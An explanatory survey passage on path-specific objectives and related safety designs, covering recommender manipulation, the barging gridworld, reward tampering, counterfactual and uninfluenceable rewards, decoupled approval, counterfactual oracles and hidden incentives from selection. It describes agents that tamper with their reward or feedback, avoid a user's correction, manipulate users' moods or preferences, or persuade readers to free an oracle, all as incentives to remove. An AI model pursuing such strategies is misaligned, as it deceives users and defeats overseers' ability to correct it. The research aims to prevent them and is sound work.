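Most agents act repeatedly, and for them it is not enough to cut the arrow from an action to the protected variable. Farquhar and colleagues split the state of the world at each step t into a protected part Z_t and an unprotected part S_t. Z_t, S_t and the agent's action A_t can all influence the reward and both parts of the state at the next step.

Suppose a recommender's posts affect how late people stay up, and tired people are easier to rile the next day. Bedtime is unprotected and mood is protected. If the designer cuts only the arrows from posts to mood, there is still a path from the post to bedtime, from bedtime to the next day's mood, and from mood to clicks. The agent could gain by keeping people awake. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues cut two sets of arrows, at the current step and at every later one:

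- from each action A_t to the next protected state, Z_{t+1};
- from each unprotected state S_t to the next protected state, Z_{t+1}.

The cuts have to include the agent's later actions because today's action can influence them. Today's post might change what a user searches for, which changes tomorrow's post, which changes the user's mood. Once both sets of arrows are cut, the only arrows into a protected state come from earlier protected states and from chance. No path runs from the current decision to any later Z, so the cut diagram has no instrumental control incentive on Z under Everitt and colleagues' path criterion.

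The arrows leading out of Z remain, so mood still affects clicks and everything else it normally affects, and the agent can still observe it. If the designer cut those arrows instead, the incentive would also disappear, but the agent would choose posts as if people's moods made no difference. With Farquhar and colleagues' cut, the agent can show different posts to an angry user and a calm one, but it can't improve its score by making a calm user angry.

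The agent repeats the calculation at each step, starting from the actual state of the world. If its last post riled a user, the next calculation starts with that user already riled. The objective ignores only the influence that the agent's current and future actions would have on the protected variables.

If the agent can observe only part of the protected state, the cut has to block paths to the hidden part too. The agent may then be unable to calculate its own score. Farquhar and colleagues note that a designer who knows the hidden part can still calculate it.

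### The three posts with the path cut

In the three-post example, the protected variable is the user's mood and the natural default is the inert post. After the inert post, 10% of users are riled and the expected number of second-round clicks is 0.54. The path-specific objective uses 0.54 as the second-round value for every post.

| Post | First-round clicks | Second-round clicks, with the mood from the inert post | Path-specific score | Ordinary score |
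|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Tailored | 0.6 | 0.54 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Inflaming | 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.04 | 1.32 |

The tailored post now scores highest. Only the inflaming post's score has changed, because it loses the 0.28 clicks it gained by riling people. Subtracting the default's score of 0.54 gives the path-specific effects, which are 0 for the default, 0.60 for the tailored post and 0.50 for the inflaming post. These equal the first-round clicks, since the only other path to a click runs through mood.

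An agent trained on the new objective gets the platform fewer clicks, 1.14 per user instead of 1.32, but it angers 10% of users instead of 80%.

Carey calls a score like this "hypothetical clicks". The agent still has an instrumental control incentive on hypothetical clicks, so it has a reason to find posts that people like. But if the inflaming post had a first-round click rate above 0.6, it would also score highest on the new objective, and the agent would rile 80% of users as a side effect.

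In this example, the choice of default doesn't change which post wins. With the inflaming post as the default, every post would get 0.82 second-round clicks, and the scores would be 0.82, 1.42 and 1.32. The tailored post would still be ahead by 0.10, because the mood adds the same amount to every post's score. The default matters more when the protected variable changes how well the agent's different actions work.

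One could also leave the path in place and use an impact measure, which here would penalise the agent for changing people's moods. In their 2023 tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt summarise an impact measure as "(Try to) avoid change" and a path-specific objective as "Don't try to change".

Suppose the penalty is proportional to the extra share of users riled, compared with the inert post. The inflaming post riles an extra 70% of users, so the tailored post wins only if the penalty is more than about 0.26 clicks per extra riled user (0.18 ÷ 0.7). To set the penalty, the designer needs some view of how bad it is to rile people, which the path-specific objective doesn't require.

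As Carey points out, an impact measure also creates an instrumental control incentive on the variable, because the agent gains by keeping it near its baseline. Designers sometimes want this. For example, if political activists are using a platform to radicalise people, an agent with an impact measure has a reason to suppress their posts. An agent with a path-specific objective has no reason to do so, and it would also leave people free to discover new interests by themselves.

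### The barging environment

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a small environment where the protected variable affects which action is best. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there late, for a small reward. The short path would bring a large reward, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river next to the path. The protected variable is the person's position, which has two possible values.

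| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a reward of 10. A designer could prevent this with a penalty for barging, and Farquhar and colleagues agree that this would work in a simple case like this one. They use a penalty only to check the results, in an "oracle" score that subtracts 11 for barging. The score stands in for what the designer cares about, and the agent never trains on it.

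The path-specific agent scores its actions as if the person's position stayed at its current value. While the person is on the short path, that path has no value to the agent even if it barges, because the person still counts as being in the way. The agent therefore takes the long path.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version of this agent that takes a random action 10% of the time, so that it sometimes barges by accident.

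| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Path-specific score | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | – | −1 |
| Path-specific, no random actions | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Takes the long path, or the short path after an accident | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent gets a much lower reward than the ordinary agent but a higher oracle score. Farquhar and colleagues assume the reward leaves out something the designer cares about, so they say the low reward is not a mistake.

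The error-prone agent's average reward is 0.53 above its oracle score. Each accident lowers the oracle score by 11 points, so the agent must have barged the person into the river in about 5% of runs. After such an accident, it deliberately takes the short path. Its next calculation starts with the person already in the river, and from there the short path is worth 10 and the long path 1. The agent would do the same if the person had slipped in on their own.

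The oracle score also favours the short path at this point. The 11-point penalty already applies, so the short path gives a total of −1 and the long path gives −10. An agent that always assumed the person was still on the path would take the long path and lose 9 points with no benefit. But the path-specific agent has no reason to help the person out of the water, because its objective removes any gain from changing the person's position.

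The published payoffs include no penalty for delay, so barging and then taking the long path would score 1 on the path-specific objective, the same as taking the long path straight away. The agent would have no reason to prefer one over the other. Any small penalty for delay would break the tie in favor of going straight to the long path, and the melting ice cream is a good reason to include one.

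Suppose each step of delay reduces the reward by 10%, and the person is really on the path. The next table gives the score for taking each first action and then the best later actions under the same assumption about the person's position.

| First action | Ordinary score | Score with position set to "path" | Score with position set to "river" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short path | 8.1 | 0.9 | 10 |
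| Barge | 9 | 0.9 | 9 |

If the designer correctly sets the position to "path", the long path scores highest. If they wrongly set it to "river", the short path scores highest, with 10. The agent then tries to take the short path, but the person is still standing there, so nothing happens. It repeats the same calculation at every step, so it never gets the ice cream, and its real reward is 0 instead of 1.

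The wrong value does not give the agent a reason to barge, because the agent's model already has the person in the river and barging scores less than the short path. But suppose 10% of the agent's actions are random, as before, and chosen uniformly. The agent keeps trying the short path until it accidentally takes the long path or barges. These accidents are equally likely, so if the episode lasts long enough, the person ends up in the river half the time, compared with about 5% of runs in the original experiment.

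## Choosing and estimating the values to assume for protected variables

A path-specific objective needs a sensible value to assume for the protected variable. In the barging environment, the agent never got its ice cream when its designer wrongly assumed that the person was already in the river. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines for choosing this imputed value, and they tested all three in the recommender simulation, where users grow to like whatever they see.

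| Baseline | Imputed value | What the designer needs | Version in the recommender simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | What the variable would become if the agent followed a trusted policy | A good simulation of the whole system | Preferences after random recommendations |
| State | A forecast from the current state, with no policy specified | Knowledge of how the variable tends to change | Each user's favourite topic gains a little at every step |
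| Fixed state | The starting value or the current value | A measurement, and reason to expect little change | Preferences at the start of the run |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rougher substitutes. In the simulation, all three slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slowing it slightly more. None meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each increased training time by less than 15%.

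A state baseline can be wrong if it is forecast from the wrong data. Suppose a platform predicts opinions from the records of people who used its old, manipulative recommender. The forecast then includes the effects of the manipulation. The new agent gains nothing by manipulating anyone, but it picks posts to suit the opinions of people who were already manipulated.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the fixed-state baseline in one place as the starting value and in another as the current value. The two are the same for a single decision, but over many decisions, an agent that uses the starting value keeps serving a user's old tastes after they have changed. Using the current value lets the agent keep up with the user, but the agent then also adapts to any change that it caused by accident.

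Whichever baseline the designer picks, the imputed value must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly. Suppose the designer estimates a user's mood from the next comment they write after seeing a post. The comment responds to the post, so the post can again affect the score through the estimated mood, and the agent can gain by angering people. Estimating mood from comments written before the post would avoid this. If the designer lets the protected variable respond to the agent's actions as it really would, the agent has the ordinary objective.

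Farquhar and colleagues add that the imputed value should not depend on the policy the agent is learning. Otherwise the target changes during training, and the standard convergence proofs no longer apply. An agent that plans as if it could not affect other decision-makers also needs an assumed value, which is a prior over what they will do.

### When the baseline changes the agent's choice

In the three-post example, the tailored post scores highest whatever mood the designer assumes, because mood adds the same number of clicks to every post's score. The ranking can change if mood affects some posts' scores more than others.

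For example, suppose the second round shows a follow-up to the first post. The follow-up to the tailored post gets a click half the time, whatever the user's mood. The follow-up to the inflaming post gets a click from 30% of calm users and 90% of riled ones.

| Share of users assumed to be riled | Score of the tailored post | Score of the inflaming post |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as after the inert post | 1.10 | 0.86 |
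| 50% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 80%, as after the inflaming post | 1.10 | 1.28 |

If the designer forecasts that more than half of users will get angry anyway, the agent shows the inflammatory post. It has no incentive to anger people, because the assumed share of angry users is the same whatever it does. But if the forecast is wrong, the agent angers many people who would have stayed calm.

### Why experiments usually cannot provide the score

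In the original three-post example, the designer can get all the data needed for the path-specific score from an experiment. They show some users the inert post and record how many end up riled, then show other users the remaining posts and record the first-round clicks. The score combines these averages with the click rates for each mood.

This stops working when an unprotected variable lies between the action and the protected variable, as bedtime does when posts keep people awake and tiredness makes them easier to rile. Suppose that people who stay up late also spend more time on the platform the next day. Bedtime then affects clicks along two paths:

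- post → bedtime → clicks;
- post → bedtime → mood → clicks.

If the designer cuts the arrow from bedtime to mood, they need two bedtimes for the same user on the same night to score the tailored post. The first path uses the bedtime after the tailored post, and the second uses the bedtime after the inert post. No experiment can show both, because each user has only one bedtime per night.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like bedtime a "recanting witness", because it tells one story along one path and a different story along another. They proved that experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect of X on Y if there is a variable W, other than X, with

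- a path from X to W that the designer keeps;
- a path from W to Y that the designer keeps;
- another path from W to Y that the designer cuts.

If no such W exists, experiments can determine the effect, provided that each chance input affects only one variable. Farquhar and colleagues restate this theorem with the condition reversed, so that the effect is unmeasurable when no such W exists, but their example and conclusion fit the original theorem.

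Avin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same antibiotics as they would have without AZT. Experiments cannot determine this effect, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. They can determine the corresponding effect for painkillers, because in the paper's diagram headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

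Avin and colleagues proved the first half of the theorem by building two models that give the same results in every possible experiment but have different path-specific effects. The next table applies the core of their construction to bedtimes, with three equally common types of user.

| Type of user | Model 1, tailored post | Model 1, inert post | Model 2, tailored post | Model 2, inert post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
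| A | Early | Late | Late | Late |
| B | Late | Early | Late | Early |
| C | Late | Early | Early | Early |

In both models, two-thirds of users stay up late after the tailored post and one-third after the inert post. Suppose that staying up late always leaves people riled the next day, and that users click only if they both stayed up late and are riled. The path-specific score of the tailored post is then the share of users who would stay up late whichever post they saw. The score is 0 in model 1, which has no such users, and 1/3 in model 2, where all the type A users qualify.

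When an agent acts over many steps, there is nearly always a recanting witness. The unprotected state just after the action usually affects later rewards both directly, along a path the designer keeps, and through the protected state, along a path the designer cuts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore conclude that experiments can determine their objective only for effects over a single step.

### Assumptions and simulations that fill the gap

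Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception. If bedtime and mood each added a fixed amount to clicks, the designer would need only the average bedtime after the tailored post and the average mood after the inert one, and experiments can measure both.

Another option is to assume that what a user would do after one post is independent of what they would do after the other. In the bedtime example, the score is then 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. No experiment can test this assumption, and it is often implausible, since someone who stays up late after one post is probably a night owl. Without it, the designer can still use the experimental results to bound the score between 0 and 1/3. The two models in the table give these two extremes.

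A simulation avoids the problem because the designer can run the same simulated user twice, with the same random numbers and a different post each time. Farquhar and colleagues intend their objective mainly for this setting. But the result is only as accurate as the simulator, and the designer cannot determine from real data whether to build the simulator like model 1 or model 2.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) shows how to frame questions about direct and indirect effects without nested counterfactuals, so that future randomised trials could test the answers. Its results closely match those of the nested approach except when there is a recanting witness, which is the case that matters most here.

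As in the barging environment, a bad estimate of the protected variable's value makes the agent plan for the wrong conditions, but it does not restore the incentive to influence that variable.

### Inferring preferences from clicks

For some protected variables, a platform can measure a policy baseline directly. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, the opinions of users with a chronological feed show, on average, what a chronological default would produce. But to run such a test, a platform has to expose people to each feed, and it has to ask them their opinions because clicks do not reveal opinions directly.

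In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating users' preferences from past clicks, before a new recommender goes live. They represent a user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results gives the user's engagement with the item.

The method relies on an assumed choice model, which gives the probability that a user with certain preferences picks each item on offer. Carroll and colleagues assume that this probability rises exponentially with engagement. They then train a neural network in three steps:

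1. The network reads what a user has seen and chosen so far, and outputs a probability distribution over their current preferences.
2. The choice model turns this distribution into a prediction of the user's next choice.
3. Training adjusts the network to make the user's actual choice more probable.

The network learns to output preferences that would explain users' choices, without ever being given their real preferences. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, Carroll and colleagues let it make an offer, draw a choice from the model, add both to the user's history and repeat. They call the preferences that develop under a random recommender "natural" and use them to approximate what would happen with no recommender. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, this approach uses a policy baseline.

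Real users' preferences are unobservable, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, with 10,000 histories of ten steps each. They made users more predictable in some regions of preference space, which gave a recommender an incentive to move them there. One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another long-term engagement. A third also planned for the long term, but its objective gave equal weight to how well the chosen items suited the user's actual, initial and natural preferences.

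| Recommender | Engagement by actual preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, combined objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but did so by giving users tastes their former selves would not have shared. The combined objective produced about 30% less engagement but kept users much closer to both baselines.

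For these results, Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on the simulated users themselves and calculated the scores from the users' true dynamics. They then repeated the long-term comparison using the learned model for both training and scoring. The ranking stayed the same, but the learned model made the manipulative recommender, the one that most needed checking, look much better than it was. It estimated the total of that recommender's three scores at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. For the recommender with the combined objective, the estimate was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52.

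The method still worked fairly well when Carroll and colleagues gave it a somewhat wrong choice model. A worse choice model also predicted choices less accurately, which a platform could notice in real data. But a platform could not check the inferred preferences themselves. Carroll and colleagues also expect the method to need much more data, and more varied data, for real people than for their simulated users.

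Their combined objective scores items by the user's natural preferences, but the user still picks items using the preferences that the recommender has given them. The objective is therefore not path-specific, because it gives the recommender a reason to keep people's preferences near the baseline, as an impact measure would. A designer could use the same estimates in a path-specific objective by simulating users who also choose items using their natural preferences.

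### Frozen models of the user

Farquhar and colleagues also interpret several older safety proposals as path-specific objectives with particular baselines. One is context swapping, which moves recommenders between groups of users and resembles a restricted policy baseline. Another is the frozen preference model, which Everitt and colleagues proposed in *Agent Incentives*. The designer trains a model of a user's preferences, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks the model predicts. Changing the real user's opinions doesn't change the frozen model, so this is a fixed-state baseline.

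Everitt and colleagues warn that the model has to predict whether the *original* user would click. In the three-post example, a model trained on old records to predict a user's total clicks from the first post they saw would predict 1.14 clicks for the tailored post and 1.32 for the inflaming one. The recommender would then show the inflaming post, even though nothing it does can change the model. A model trained only on first-round clicks would predict 0.6 and 0.5, so the recommender would show the tailored post. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own.

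*Discovering Agents* (2022) treats this problem as a reason to doubt incentive analysis based on ordinary causal influence diagrams. It adds a second node for each variable to represent the rule that sets it. If the designer fits the click model to past behaviour, a change in how posts influence people would change the model's predictions, and therefore what the recommender learns to do. The recommender is adapting to how it influences people, but the ordinary diagram is the same whichever data the designer used. The paper concludes that one can trust the ordinary diagram only when the rules for non-decision variables do not depend on other rules.

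### Current reward functions

The protected variable can also be the agent's own reward function, if the agent can rewrite the code or influence the people who update it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse a remedy in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that they trace back to Jürgen Schmidhuber. At each step, the agent predicts the future consequences of its actions and scores them with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by making its future reward function more generous.

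This is a fixed-state baseline that uses the current value. If it used the starting value instead, the agent would ignore every later correction from its users.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the method in a small grid world where an agent should collect diamonds but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also alter the reward function by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

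An agent's behavior under the current reward function depends on how it predicts its own later actions. If it expects to follow whatever reward function it has at the time, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because a correction would make it stop. If it plans as though it will keep following the current function, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. The user then corrects the function, and the agent collects diamonds.

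Only the second agent fits Farquhar and colleagues' scheme. The first agent scores outcomes with a fixed function, but its action can still affect the next reward function and, through it, the agent's next action. Removing the protected variable from the score is not enough if the variable can still affect the score through the agent's later decisions.

The second agent also requires the assumptions that its reward function scores the state of the world, not the reward function itself, and affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption fails if, for example, other people can read the function. The agent might then rewrite the function to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

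### Counterfactual and uninfluenceable rewards

An agent that uses its current reward function accepts corrections but does not plan for them. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider agents that learn what their reward function should be while they act. They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent can discover it but not affect it.

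For example, an agent might be told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time. It could then write its own. Doing so would be pointless if it instead had to maximise the reward function that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. In general, the designer chooses a default policy, works out which reward function the agent would have learned under it, and uses that function whatever the agent really does. This is a policy baseline with the reward function as the protected variable. The counterfactual oracle applies a similar idea to question-answering systems.

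Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. A banker gets a reward of 10 for reaching the money, a doctor gets 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and each move subtracts 0.1. An ordinary learner adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. The default policy is to ask the mother, so the counterfactual learner adopts the answer she would have given.

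| What the parents would answer | Ordinary learner | Its score | Counterfactual learner | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |

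In the first two cases, the learners can already predict what the parents would say. The ordinary learner still makes a pointless trip to get an answer that gives it a higher reward, or avoids asking when the answer would lower its reward. The counterfactual learner scores better partly because Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's answer as correct.

They also define a weaker condition, *unriggable*, under which the agent cannot change what it will learn on average. A chess example shows why this isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards for the two colors, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. White's victory is still the goal half the time, so the average hasn't changed, but the agent now gets its reward by losing, which is much easier.

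Counterfactual rewards use a default policy that runs from the start of the agent's life, while Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective restarts the default from the real situation at every step. A counterfactual agent may therefore ignore a real correction. For example, if users change the reward function after seeing the agent do something harmful, the agent may ignore the change because they would not have made it under the safe default. To address this, Everitt and colleagues suggest also making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process itself, so that its users can replace it.

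The agent also still has a reason to find out what its reward function would have been. This is usually helpful, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent might interrogate its user by force.

### Decoupled approval

The last of these designs, from *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), trains an agent on a supervisor's approval of individual actions and does not require anyone to predict what would have happened under a default. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

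Suppose an agent can help, which earns an approval of 1, or press a button, which earns 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, pressing scores 10 and helping scores 1, so it learns to press. Now suppose the agent instead gets feedback on an action chosen independently of the one it takes, and it presses the button with probability p. Feedback on helping then averages 1 + 10p, and feedback on pressing averages 10p. Helping scores 1 more for every value of p, so the agent learns to help.

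Uesato and colleagues prove this for any tampering that adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the question. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) its true approval, c the amount that tampering adds, and ∇log π(k) the direction of change that makes k more likely. The average update to the policy is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

The last term splits into a product because c depends on the action taken, which is independent of k. The second factor is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so tampering has no effect on learning on average.

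The method was tested in a 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the agent's feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing the blocks. A network trained on rewards that the agent could not alter provided the approval, standing in for a well-informed supervisor.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
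| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval. The agent maximises approval one step at a time, so it has no reason to seek out future chances to tamper. Decoupling reduced tampering further. With policy gradients, it lowered the rate to that of an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and presumably disturbed them only by accident.

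Farquhar and colleagues interpret decoupled approval as a policy baseline in which the default is the agent's own current policy. That is an odd policy to trust, since it may already be tampering, and using it contradicts their advice that the baseline should not depend on the policy being trained. It works because tampering adds the same amount to every option, which is also why any baseline works in the three-post example.

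Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real situations. An action might raise only the feedback about itself, for example if an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is helpful. Suppose pressing the button adds 10 only to feedback about pressing. A question about helping then gets 1, and a question about pressing still gets 10p. An agent that presses less than 10% of the time learns to help, but one that presses more often learns to press even more. They suspect the method remains safe if such actions are rare enough at every step, but have not proved it.

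## Cutting the paths through the agent's own future inputs

A path-specific objective requires the designer to name a protected variable and assume a value for it. A seemingly easier approach is myopic training, which scores each action only on its immediate reward. In the three-post example, that means counting only first-round clicks, which favours the tailored post.

Myopic training can fail if another part of the process rewards long-term results. Suppose a company trains many recommenders on first-round clicks, then regularly deletes those with the fewest total clicks and copies those with the most. Recommenders that happen to show the inflaming post get more total clicks, so they become more common, even though none was trained on second-round clicks.

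Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. It can be desirable, as when a collision warning system prevents the crashes it predicts. But a recommender can also become more accurate by making its users more predictable, or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the algorithm would not learn to act on it, however long it trained. They built small tests to find out which training methods keep the incentive hidden.

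### How selection undoes short-sighted training

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. With squared error as the loss, doing this adds about 0.25 to the current loss and removes the variance of the first number from the next round's loss. A learner that does this is sacrificing accuracy now to make its future inputs easier to predict.

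The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Current move | Reward if it cooperated last time | Reward if it defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | −1 |
| Defect | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. A properly myopic agent therefore defects, which is what the designers want in this test. An agent that cooperates is giving up reward now to improve its own future inputs.

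Ordinary myopic training passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed both tests because the selection step favours cooperators. As the table shows, an agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −0.5.

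This happened even when selection was based on only a single round of rewards. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its latest reward already includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

The same correlation can mislead an agent without any outer selection. Krueger and colleagues tested a Q-learner that counted only immediate rewards and chose a random move 10% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly saw the reward for cooperating when it had just cooperated and the reward for defecting when it had just defected. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time. These runs began with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without one, the agent always learned to defect.

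### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then benefits the next learner in that copy instead of itself, so cooperating no longer helps it survive selection. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learners ended up mostly cooperating.

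It did not work in the recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later borrowed, which had ten types of users and ten types of articles. Users grew to like whatever they saw, and they came back more often when the articles suited them. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps selection favoured the most accurate. Selection raised accuracy faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated. Selection produced more shift than ordinary training at the same accuracy, but only above 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues built the shift into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can amplify it but does not show how large it is on real platforms.

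Adding context swapping to selection did not noticeably reduce the shift. Krueger and colleagues suggest the method doesn't suit this environment, because the copies develop different audiences that need different recommendations.

Farquhar and colleagues say swapping differs from a proper policy baseline in two ways. First, each learner returns to environments it has already influenced. With twenty copies, it comes back every twenty steps and can still benefit from what it did there, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. Second, the copies diverge after the start, whereas a policy baseline begins again from the actual situation at every decision. When Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation, swapping slowed the drift in preferences at first but eventually increased it.

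### Predictions that make themselves true

A system that only answers questions can also influence its later inputs, because people act on its answers. If it is rewarded for accuracy, it can gain by choosing a prediction that will come true because people believe it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), which other authors cite as *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposes a way to remove this gain. The paper calls a question-answering AI an oracle and its proposed design a counterfactual oracle.

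The oracle works as follows. Before anyone reads an answer, a random event occasionally "erases" it. After an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Let o be the answer, F the quantity it predicts and E the erasure. The reward is

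I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule, such as negative squared error, for which the best answer is the expected value. The oracle does best by answering E[F | E], the value it expects if nobody reads the answer. Even an answer that persuaded its readers to set the oracle free would earn nothing, because the oracle gets no reward when there are readers.

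An ordinary oracle's answer can affect its score along two paths:

- answer → score, because the scoring system compares the answer with the outcome;
- answer → readers → outcome → score.

The counterfactual oracle keeps only the first path. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does. Only the copy where nobody reads the answer has an arrow to the reward. This resembles a policy baseline with silence as the default, but the designer doesn't have to estimate what would happen under the default, because it actually happens whenever an answer is erased.

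The drawback is that the oracle learns only from erased answers. If 1% of answers are erased, a hundred questions provide one training example, and nobody can use the answer to that one. The questions must also have outcomes that an automatic system can measure. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, for example, people must be willing to test it even if the answer is erased before they see it. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might expect this and predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning. Users then see every answer, but the oracle needs a good model of a world in which nobody reads its answers.

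Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment shows another drawback. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, and the company then makes 7.8. An oracle scored on published predictions would predict 10.5, the only prediction that is still correct after people read it. In the experiment, the counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for published ones.

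Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, since people who ask a question know they will read the answer. The objection matters for a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed and whose investors will read the answer too. It matters less for warnings, because someone who asks about a coming danger may want to know what will happen if nobody reacts, so that they can prevent it.

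A different problem arises when an oracle is asked for a prediction that stays true after publication, because several predictions may qualify. In Heitzig's example, a startup's chance of success becomes 10% if the oracle announces 10%, and 90% if it announces 90%, so the oracle can choose the startup's chances. Heitzig would have it instead report a set of values determined by a fixed mathematical rule, which removes the oracle's choice but not the answer's influence. For simple questions, and if people's reactions meet a mild condition, the set is a range. It runs from what would happen without information to the value reached by repeatedly publishing a prediction and updating it. For the company above, the successive predictions are 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, so the range would be 6 to 10.5. The method requires honest estimates of how people would react to each possible answer,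 and Heitzig notes that ordinary scoring rules are poor at eliciting sets.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a way to test whether a predictor exploits its influence. Researchers would tell the model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A bias towards simple experiments would suggest that the model steers towards futures that are easy to predict.

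### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

Counterfactual oracles only answer questions. For agents that act over many steps, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which combines myopic training with approval from an overseer who thinks ahead. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps.

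Suppose a task has three steps. Let a₁ be the first action, s₁, s₂ and s₃ the situations that follow, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ the rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first action on three paths:

- a₁ → s₁ → r₁
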